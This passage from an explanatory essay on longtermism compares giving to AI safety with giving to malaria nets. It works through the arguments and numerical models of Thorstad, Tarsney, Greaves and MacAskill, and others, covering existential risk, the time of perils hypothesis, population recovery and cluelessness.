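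A reader in the discussion thread suggested that, since humanity will probably miss the best future, it may be wiser to stop aiming for it and keep improving society from where it is. MacAskill's own goal is close to this. He wants to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people keep their options open and make major decisions thoughtfully. This goal answers much of the objection, but it also makes the 72 points a poor guide to what the work can achieve, since that figure depends on humanity getting all the way to the best future.

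### If the future is bad on balance

If the future would contain more bad than good, raising the chance of survival makes things worse, while improving the future's quality still helps. Suppose the future's value, given survival, is −10% of the best attainable. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% then lowers expected value by 2 points, while raising quality by one point at 80% survival adds 0.8. In Ord's framework, a gain is good in any future, but multiplying the value curve by 1.01 makes a negative future worse.

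A commenter on MacAskill's post said survival could turn out badly because people might never end the suffering of wild animals, or might create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. MacAskill agreed that a bad outcome was possible and said this was part of the motivation for working on the quality of the future. The series concentrates on making good futures better, but Moorhouse said this was to keep the argument focused and that neither author thinks bad futures are very unlikely.

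Whether a future is bad on balance also depends on how happiness is weighed against suffering. On the total view, a thousand lives at −100 and 200,000 lives at +1 add up to a good outcome, although the first group live in torment and the second have lives barely worth living. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* calls such a result the Very Repugnant Conclusion and reports that MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to his favoured view. Anyone who rejects such trade-offs will find it much harder to call a long future good, even if most people in it were happy.

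### Animals in the long-term future

In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit (2025) argue that longtermists have wrongly left animals out of their estimates. There are about 10¹⁵ vertebrates in the oceans and 10¹¹ on land, or roughly 100,000 for every human. If that ratio lasted, animals would matter more in total than humans unless a typical animal's welfare counted for less than 1/100,000 of a person's.

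Many wild species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, so some writers conclude that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature. Browning and Veit doubt this but accept that wild animals suffer a great deal. They are more confident that most farm animals have bad lives. Broiler chickens, for example, live in crowded sheds, and many go lame because breeders have selected them for rapid growth.

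Farm animals affect the value of human survival more directly than wild animals do, because factory farming would end if humans went extinct, whereas many wild animals might live on. People raise and kill about 70 billion chickens a year, nearly nine for each person alive. If each chicken's life were as bad as six weeks of an average human life is good, chickens' lives alone would cancel out the value of all human lives.

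That would make a million-year future bad only if factory farming lasted for much of it. If factory farming ended within a thousand years, it would affect at most a thousandth of that time. Browning and Veit think it may not end without more effort, since the number of farmed animals keeps rising even as more people become vegan.

Animals might also become a small minority. MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one within the Solar System, because they could live in many more environments and use far more of the Sun's energy. Browning and Veit answer the general point about animals becoming a minority by arguing that settlers might take farm animals with them or create whole ecosystems on other planets. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives excludes both space settlement and digital minds, so a donor who uses it has the least reason to ignore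 animals.

Browning and Veit discuss changing how many animals exist, for example by replacing farmed meat with meat grown from cells, and how well they live, perhaps even by breeding animals that suffer less. The two would support destroying wild habitats to prevent suffering only if nobody could improve the animals' lives instead. They think the most promising option is to change human values before they become fixed, including the values people give to AI systems. They don't estimate what any of this would cost or achieve, so their chapter gives a reason to include animals in the comparison but doesn't show which project is best.

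### Would population recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Even if the future is good, preventing extinction may not deserve priority over other ways to protect it. Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a war that kills 99% of people, because the survivors could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view for the sake of argument and ask whether the population would recover.

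They assume that governments care only about people alive now, and spend on each risk until an extra dollar does the same short-term good whichever risk it is spent on. A longtermist with a small budget should then compare risks by what they call the long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe, divided by the percentage of current lives lost. For extinction this is 100% divided by 100%, or 1. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people and left every later generation 10% smaller, its ratio would also be 1, and preventing it would be just as good a use of money. Extinction has the higher ratio only if the population at least partly recovers from the smaller catastrophe.

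Three models of fertility give different answers:

- In the social determinants model, norms about family size decide how many children people have. If half the population died, later populations would stay half as large as they would have been, so the ratio is 1.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more resources and can afford more children, so population returns to its old level and the ratio is below 1.
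- In the Barro–Becker model, survivors earn higher wages because labour is scarce. They can afford more children, but time spent on children now costs them more in lost pay, so the ratio can be above or below 1.

With standard values for the third model, Alexandrie and Eden find that population partly recovers if fewer than about 13% of people die. If more die, the population loss grows over time, and the ratio is highest when about 35% die. They take this only as a sign that some smaller catastrophes might deserve more attention than extinction. A forum summary of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* adds that donors can't usually choose one level of severity, because money for pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of both mild and extreme pandemics.

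Recovery also depends on what else a catastrophe destroys. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories and other capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same, and so would the number of children people chose to have. Population would remain half as large, even in the Barro–Becker model. A pandemic that killed as many people but left capital intact could have a very different long-run effect.

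The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on bed nets for each life saved, plus $40,000 on new capital for that person. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness, but about a quarter of their figure for AI safety.

In the social determinants model, nets need no extra capital to have a lasting effect. Saving 0.025 lives out of eight billion would enlarge every later generation by the same proportion, adding about 300 lives on the restricted estimate. Nets would then do three times as much good as AI safety, which adds 100 lives.

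But this requires the effect to last a million years. If limited resources returned population to its old path after a thousand years, nets would add only about 0.3 lives. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking such estimates literally, since technology might completely change how people reproduce.

Economists generally think the Malthusian model explains modern fertility poorly, because people in richer countries have fewer children. The model could apply again if people inclined to have large families gradually became more common, or if machine labour grew until it ran short of energy or land. It also seems to fit the largest futures, in which civilisation expands until it runs out of room. The argument for prioritising the prevention of extinction is therefore stronger on the main estimate, where those futures account for most of the expected lives, than on the restricted one.

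Even in a Malthusian future, permanently adding resources would permanently raise population. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay in settling other galaxies makes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. To do as much good as AI safety does in the test case, spending $100 would have to bring that settlement forward by nearly two days.

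## Checking whether a benefit lasts

Most of what people do matters less and less as time passes. A flood wall protects a town for some decades, until it crumbles, the town moves, or people would have built a better one anyway. Philosophers say an act's expected effects "wash out" when they shrink over time like this. If this happened to every act, near-term effects would matter most, and strong longtermism would be false however large the far future was.

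Longtermists reply that a few acts can move the world into one persistent state rather than another. A persistent state is one that will probably last extremely long once the world enters it. Extinction is the clearest example, and a locked-in regime might be another. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that democracy, totalitarianism and oligarchy might each be stable if it spread across the whole world, so promoting democracy now might give humanity a better outcome for a very long time. They are much less sure of this than about extinction, because enormous numbers of people have tried for thousands of years to influence values and institutions in competing directions, and no clear mechanism would make any success permanent.

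Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* sets out what a plan to produce a lasting benefit requires. The target state has to be much better than the alternative, and people have to be able to make it more likely. The target state also has to last once it is reached, and the alternative would have to last if nobody intervened. Saving a country's constitution achieves little in the long run if the next government will abolish it, or if the country would have adopted the same constitution ten years later anyway. A change can also last without benefiting anyone, as when someone buries a rustproof object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years.

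If events that cancel the benefit occur at a steady rate of *r* per year, the share of the expected benefit left after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At 1% a year, 37% is left after a century and about 0.005% after a thousand years. At one in a million a year, 99.9% is left after a thousand years. This reduces the total expected benefit just as a discount rate would, but only because the benefit may have disappeared, not because later people matter less.

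### If the danger never passes

Surviving this century does not put humanity in a persistent state if the next century is just as dangerous. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows from this, using a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

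*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is

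*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Because the risk *r* cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more catastrophes, but humanity survives for less time before the next one. Even removing this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% is a 5% cut and gains 0.05 centuries, while going from 2% to 1% is a 50% cut and gains 0.5. Many people who want more spending on existential risk also think the risk is very high, which weakens their case in this model. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100.

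The same one-point cut in this century's risk gains far more if the risk falls afterwards. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries. The cut then adds 100 expected centuries, 2,000 times as much as before.

In the test case, donating $100 to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². With 10¹⁰ lives per century and a constant 20% risk per century, survival is worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, so the donation saves about 0.05 lives. The same amount spent on nets saves 0.025. AI safety is therefore twice as good as nets, compared with 4,000 times as good on the restricted estimate. Of the 0.05 lives, 0.04 fall after this century. That is 1.6 times what nets achieve, which is too low a ratio for Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism.

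The same model gives the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives if the risk after this century is 0.01% per century, since humanity would then last another 10,000 centuries on average. The earlier calculation in effect assumed that the danger would pass.

The figure of 0.05 lives also combines a pessimistic total risk of 20% with Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% for AI, so nearly all of the risk has to come from something else. If AI accounted for 10 of the 20 percentage points, and $1 billion still prevented 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 would save five lives, 200 times as many as nets. About one of those five lives would fall within this century, which is still 40 times as many as nets save, so the donor would have a strong reason to choose AI safety without considering the far future.

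Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would restore the enormous values that longtermists expect. If risk stays constant at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries at today's value. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the present one, the cut is worth 0.5 centuries. It is worth 4.5 if value grows with the square of that number, and 60.5 if value grows with the cube, as it might during rapid space settlement. Assuming a lower risk makes far more difference. At 0.2% per century, the cut is worth about 50 centuries with proportional growth, 50,000 with square growth and 75 million with cubic growth.

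A longer-lasting intervention does not help much. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only 0.56 centuries, and even cutting it by nine-tenths forever is worth 45 centuries.

### Whether there is a time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering how to destroy themselves, with only some surviving long enough to control their technology.

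The hypothesis restores most of the value of AI safety only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows how many lives $100 spent on AI safety would save if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
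| 1% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

At a 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. Its chance of surviving fifty is about one in 70,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards.

It is not obvious why the risk should fall. Pessimists think it is high because people have invented very destructive technologies, and Thorstad points out that later technologies will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has not yet developed virtues such as patience and unity.

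Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to estimate what unity could achieve. Suppose a government rules 5% of the world's population and cares only about its own people. If it governed everyone, it would care about 20 times as many people, so existential risk would become at most 20 times as important to it. The increase would be smaller for China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people. The hypothesis has risk falling from 20% to 0.01%, which is a factor of 2,000. The comparison is rough, because a united world would also lose some of the rivalries that cause the risk, but it shows how large a change the hypothesis needs.

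Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers from producing consumer goods to producing safety. In his economic model, risk is proportional to *C*^*ε*/*H*^*β*, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and the exponents set how strongly each affects risk. If both exponents are 1, a society that doubles its consumption and quadruples its safety output halves its risk. Risk might rise for centuries, but if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, and does not raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it, the best allocation of workers eventually drives risk towards zero.

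Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several objections. Engineered pathogens and dangerous AI come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And real societies may not choose the best allocation, because each country would prefer others to pay for safety that benefits everyone. Greaves and Tarsney add that faster growth could increase the risk from AI if it meant that advanced systems were built sooner, by governments and companies with worse values than those that would have built them later.

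Space settlement would protect humanity against disasters that strike a single planet, such as asteroid impacts. But Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of the total risk. A hostile AI or an engineered virus that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars as well. The distances between stars would give better protection, but settling many star systems will take millennia. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving even twenty centuries is about 1%.

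The argument most relevant to the test case is that AI could end the time of perils. A wise and very capable AI system, or a world government advised by one, might detect and stop every later threat. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper, so his case against the hypothesis is incomplete because it leaves out an argument many longtermists would use to defend it. The AI would need good aims, the ability to keep them for a very long time, and enough power to stop everyone else. Concentrating that much power could also lock in a bad regime. Still, if advanced AI is likely to bring either catastrophe or lasting protection, the danger will be over fairly soon, and safety research could affect which one happens.

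These objections make the hypothesis doubtful but not nearly impossible, and even a modest credence in it is enough to account for most of the expected benefit. If a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century, AI safety saves about 1.05 lives per $100 on average, 42 times as many as nets. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

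Tarsney notes that a constant risk of unknown size behaves like a falling one, because long survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. If every risk between 0% and 100% per century starts out equally likely, the chance of extinction in the first century is 1 in 2. After 99 centuries of survival, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 101.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, and it seems to be the best answer to the simple model. It also means that a donor who doubts the time of perils is giving mainly for the sake of a future they consider unlikely.

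### Three alleged mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

One alleged mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the total risk over the future. Nick Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is correct if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of humanity surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century.

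People today may be able to reduce the risk over the next century or two, but they have little influence on the risk a thousand centuries from now. Later generations would have to keep it low themselves, often through sacrifices and mostly for the benefit of people not yet born. A few careless generations could undo the work of all the others, because one century at a 10% risk adds about as much danger as 100,000 centuries at a risk of one in a million each.

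Another alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers a project leaves in place. People saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider a $250 billion programme against pandemics. One of their methods puts the extinction risk from pandemics between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century, and the programme's cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this cost with a constant total risk of 20% per century and gets $7,100 to $20,000, even if the programme works in every future century. If it works only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

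The remaining objection is that the future population may be much smaller than longtermists assume. They often estimate how many people a place could support, then assume that about that many will live there. But women now have about 2.3 children each on average, and the number is falling. Once it drops below about two, each generation is smaller than the last. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future lives, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.03 lives, barely more than the same amount spent on bed nets.

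Groups that have large families might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children often do not copy their parents' family size, and that disposable nappies, washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. But it is also bold to assume that a trend of a few decades will continue for thousands of years. A 10% chance that population holds steady at ten billion lives per century for a million years is enough to give ten lives per $100. Thorstad also acknowledges that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill the available room much more readily than humans do.

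The first two objections matter only if the danger continues, and Thorstad's paper largely leaves out the time of perils. If later centuries are very safe, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point also raises the chance of a very long future by nearly one point, and the background risk soon stops mattering. The objection about population would remain even if the danger passed, because it does not depend on the level of risk.

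### Tarsney's models

Tarsney asks whether the case for longtermism holds under cautious assumptions about how long a benefit lasts. He thinks the obstacle to improving the far future is much more likely to be a lack of knowledge than a lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of precise instructions for governments, and include enough new scientific discoveries to persuade them to follow it.

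In Tarsney's example, a donor could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries and produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and only benefits after those thousand years count. Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work, of which $1 million buys 20,000, so the donation raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the test case, $1 million lowers the chance of a catastrophe this century by 10⁻⁸, a change 500,000 times as large.

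The benefit ends when something happens that makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation, or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive and take their place. Such events occur at a constant rate of *r* per year. The expected value of the donation is

*p* ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

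where *p* is the change in the chance of survival, *v*ₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, *v*ₛ is the value produced around each settled star each year, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars people have reached by time *t*.

In the steady state model, people never leave the solar system, so *n*(*t*) is always zero. They produce six billion years of healthy life every year, for at most 500 million years. In the cubic growth model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. An average star supports 300 million people. The settled region is a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. Over some ranges, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the donation about 10,000 times as valuable.

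The table shows the value of the donation as a multiple of what public health would achieve with the same money.

| Rate of cancelling events per year | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With cubic growth, reducing existential risk is the better use of the money if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. Tarsney finds it plausible but far from obvious that *r* is this low. In the steady state, *r* must be below 0.000000012 per year, or one event in about 83 million years. This is extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that. But the steady state result depends heavily on the cautious inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of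 survival by 10⁻¹⁰, and life in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the threshold would rise to 0.6% per year.

Thorstad thinks the assumed speed of settlement is too optimistic. Settlers with a new planet to fill would have little reason to leave at once. If they take a thousand years to fill it and then travel five light-years to the next star, humanity spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold in the cubic model then falls to 0.0000145 per year, about a tenth of Tarsney's figure.

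Tarsney argues against relying on a single value of *r* and a single model. Suppose a donor gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance to large-scale space settlement and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance to *r* being one in a million per year or lower. The donation is then worth at least 47 times as much as one to public health. This rises to about 160 billion times as much if the donor also allows small chances of much faster space travel and of computers that use a star's whole energy output to run happy minds. One reviewer suggested that the probability of such scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

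Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives this challenge for anyone willing to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities. On some reasonable views about the world, however, the case depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. Tarsney also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With cubic growth and a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years. Because *r* matters so much, preventing extinction is probably a better aim than institutional reform, which later generations could easily undo or achieve for themselves.

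### How many decisions have lasting effects

Even if some acts have lasting effects, such acts may be rare. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, accepts that NASA's asteroid survey may have been one, because extinction is permanent and astronomers can predict asteroids' paths unusually well. But he argues that the far future is not what matters most in the great majority of decisions, partly because large long-term effects are improbable. For example, if the possible long-term effects of an act follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million, and the chance of saving billions adds practically nothing to the average.

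The evidence comes from persistence studies, in which economists look for present-day effects of events long ago. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed places.

Some effects do seem to have lasted. Societies that adopted the plough early may still divide work more sharply between men and women, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the parts of Africa it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and disputed, and that most of these events also had enormous effects at the time. The studies are good evidence that societies tend to recover from ordinary shocks, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to recover.

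Thorstad doubts that work on AI risk is as clear a case as asteroid detection. The AI industry is large and rich, so even wealthy donors may struggle to change its course. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. But many longtermists came to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and after a dispute in late 2023 they lost their places on its board. People may also not know their best options, and they have little record of forecasting successfully over such long periods.

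Greaves and Tarsney take the standard argument for longtermism as given and ask how far it extends beyond the minimal case for putting more resources into reducing technological risks. Of the other ways to improve the far future, they find long-term investment and space settlement the most promising. They are less convinced by faster economic growth, because it may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. They also think some indirect ways of lowering technological risks look worthwhile, such as better forecasting and stronger health systems in poor countries.

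Most decisions do not offer a choice between AI safety and something else. A transport minister, for example, can't give the bus budget to AI researchers. Expansive longtermists, who think the far future matters most in nearly every decision, could answer that even small choices affect it. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which slightly changes the far future. Greaves and Tarsney call this the many levers argument and find it suggestive but inconclusive. The argument depends on astronomical stakes. If the best work on existential risk is only 10 or 100 times as good as bed nets, a breakfast's effect on the far future is probably too small to matter more than how it tastes.

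The same ratio determines how much the world should spend on reducing existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world now spends 0.001% of its output on this, and that each doubling of that spending adds as much value as the previous doubling, and likewise for consumption. If an extra dollar for risk reduction does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%.

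If we treat nets as equivalent to cash for the very poor, the ratios from the test case give answers that are similarly far apart. With a constant 20% risk, AI safety does twice as much good as nets, and the best level of spending is 0.05% of world output. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets, and the best level is 50% of world output.

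## Judging effects that nobody can foresee

A lasting effect is worth paying for only if it is good on balance. Research meant to make AI safer could lead to dangerous systems being built sooner, and even saving a child could have harmful consequences centuries later. The comparison between nets and AI safety has so far left out such harms. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

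### When unknown effects cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman in an apparent act of mercy. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Much smaller acts can have consequences on this scale. Helping a stranger across the road can delay a few drivers, who get home later and conceive different children, and those children affect who is born in every later generation. Lenman argued that if an act's total consequences determine whether it is right, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

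Greaves replied in a 2016 paper that such effects give no reason to prefer one option to another. Helping the stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on. Suppose that helping does 1 unit of good now and also makes the far future either a million units better or a million units worse, with equal probability. The far-future effect will matter far more to how things turn out, but its expected value is zero, so it has no bearing on the decision. Helping therefore has an expected value of 1.

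Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The reply relies on treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours either. That principle leads to contradictions in some other problems, but it seems safe here because every story about one option's effects has a matching story about the other's. Greaves and MacAskill accept the reply for everyday choices but think AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect. They think it too pessimistic to insist that the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

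### When the reasons conflict

The possible long-run benefits of bed nets aren't each offset by an equally likely harm of the same size. Children who survive may add to the population for generations, which could mean more inventors or more pressure on land and climate. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer, so the population could also end up smaller. AI safety research has a similar problem. A technique that makes a system follow instructions lowers the risk of losing control of it, but also makes the system easier to sell, which brings in money to build more powerful ones.

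Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. The donor has real reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, and others to expect the opposite, but no clear way to weigh them against each other. These reasons are very unlikely to balance exactly, so the donor can't treat the difference as zero.

Some philosophers conclude that the donor should not settle on a single probability. They represent the donor's beliefs as imprecise credences, using a set of probability functions. Each function gives a precise probability to every possibility and fits the evidence reasonably well. On the usual rule, one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it the higher expected value.

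On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, giving $100 to AI safety is worth 100 lives if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². Suppose that the donation will either do that or raise the chance by the same amount. On one probability function, the good result has a probability of 60%, so the donation is worth 60 − 40 = 20 lives. On another, the probability is 45%, so the donation is worth 45 − 55 = −10 lives. If $100 for nets saves 0.025 lives on both functions, AI safety is better on the first and worse on the second, so neither option is better than the other.

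Being unable to rank the two donations doesn't make them equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if the AI donation saved one extra life for certain, its values would be 21 and −9, and the donor still couldn't rank it against nets.

Because the future is so large, the dispute is very sensitive to small differences in probability. With these numbers, AI safety does better than nets on any probability function that gives the good result a probability above 50.0125%. A donor who is sure that the research is even slightly more likely to help than to harm should prefer it, but a donor whose set includes a function at exactly 50% can't prefer it.

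Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether imprecise credences are ever rational. They doubt that any reasonable set of credence functions would include one on which AI safety research saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, although they are less sure of this than of the same claim about a single probability. This reply extends their answer to the charge that their inputs are arbitrary, and it mainly addresses functions on which the research does too little good. It is less convincing against those on which the research does harm, because a donor can believe that money can change a lot and still be unsure whether the change would be good or bad.

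Imprecision has its own problems. Suppose the donor holds a voucher for the improved AI donation with the extra life. Neither it nor a voucher for nets is better, so the donor may swap one for the other. For the same reason, the donor may then swap the nets voucher for an ordinary AI voucher, which is worse on every function than the original. This is called a money pump. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that the argument assumes the donor must treat the second swap as though the first had never happened, whereas a donor who remembers the first swap can refuse the second.

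### Whether ordinary charities escape

Mogensen argued in a 2021 paper, *Maximal Cluelessness*, that giving to mosquito nets because their benefits are so well documented doesn't avoid the problem of unforeseeable effects. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Judging by direct effects, hardly anyone who wants to do the most good would choose Make-A-Wish.

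But a donor who cares equally about everyone has to count the indirect effects too. Saving many lives changes population, economies and politics in ways that could matter far more in total than the lives themselves, and there is evidence both that these changes do good and that they do harm. A reasonable set of probability functions will then include some on which the Against Malaria Foundation does more good overall and some on which Make-A-Wish does. Mogensen applies the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function, so the donor may give to either charity.

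Even tiny indirect effects can outweigh the direct ones. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a change of 1 in 4 million billion in the chance of extinction is worth 0.025 lives, as much as the direct effect of the nets. That change is 1/4,000 of the one that $100 for AI safety is supposed to make. A donor who can't rule out an effect that small, in either direction, doesn't know whether buying nets is better than doing nothing.

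Cluelessness therefore weakens the case for strong longtermism without strengthening the case for near-term charity. If neither donation is better, it is false that the best options are the ones that do most for the far future, and also false that nets are the better use of $100. To defend choosing nets, the donor needs a reason to leave the nets' distant effects out of the comparison.

### Preferring known odds

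A dislike of unknown odds might seem to be that reason. In a 1961 example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer that urn when betting on black. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It seems to favour nets, since the odds that a net will save a life are much better known than the odds that AI research will prevent a catastrophe.

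Greaves and MacAskill reply that it matters what the ambiguity is about. Suppose someone will already receive $100 if the next ball from the second urn is red. They can add a free $100 bet on black, either on that same ball or on a ball from the first urn. If they bet on the same ball, they will receive exactly $100. If they bet on the first urn, their expected total could be anything from $50 to $150, depending on the unknown share of red balls in the second urn. Someone who dislikes ambiguity about the final result should therefore bet on the second urn, even though the odds of that bet are unknown.

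Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about how the world turns out, not how clear their own contribution is. Published estimates of extinction risk already range from about 1% to 50%, and they see no reason to think that spending on pandemic preparedness makes the odds facing the world any more ambiguous. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though they cite philosophers who defend it. Their first reply is more useful because it works even if those philosophers are right. But it shows only that choosing bed nets may not reduce ambiguity, and doesn't establish that funding AI safety would.

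### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The examples above assume that the donor can at least list the possible outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Helping the scientific and industrial revolutions happen sooner might have been the best project available, but nobody then could have considered it. This person might instead have backed efforts to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today may be in a similar position, and they know from history that they have probably missed something important, a condition philosophers call conscious unawareness.

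Greaves and MacAskill think the expected value method can cope with this:

- People always work with simplified descriptions of the world. Learning more detail might change a decision, but so might learning any other fact, and a choice can be rational given what the person knew.
- The donor can add a catch-all possibility to the list, "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value.
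- There may be much better options that nobody has thought of, but that doesn't undermine the assessment of the known ones. The case for strong longtermism needs only a minimum figure for how much good people can do.

They add that their estimates for AI safety remain reasonable after allowing for unawareness.

The catch-all is the most disputed of these replies. Suppose a donor gives it a probability of 30%, and expects a $100 donation to AI safety to save 100 lives if one of the known possibilities comes true. Those possibilities contribute 70 lives to its expected value. The donation then has positive expected value only if its average effect within the catch-all is better than a loss of about 233 lives. The donor's evidence doesn't seem to determine whether this is so.

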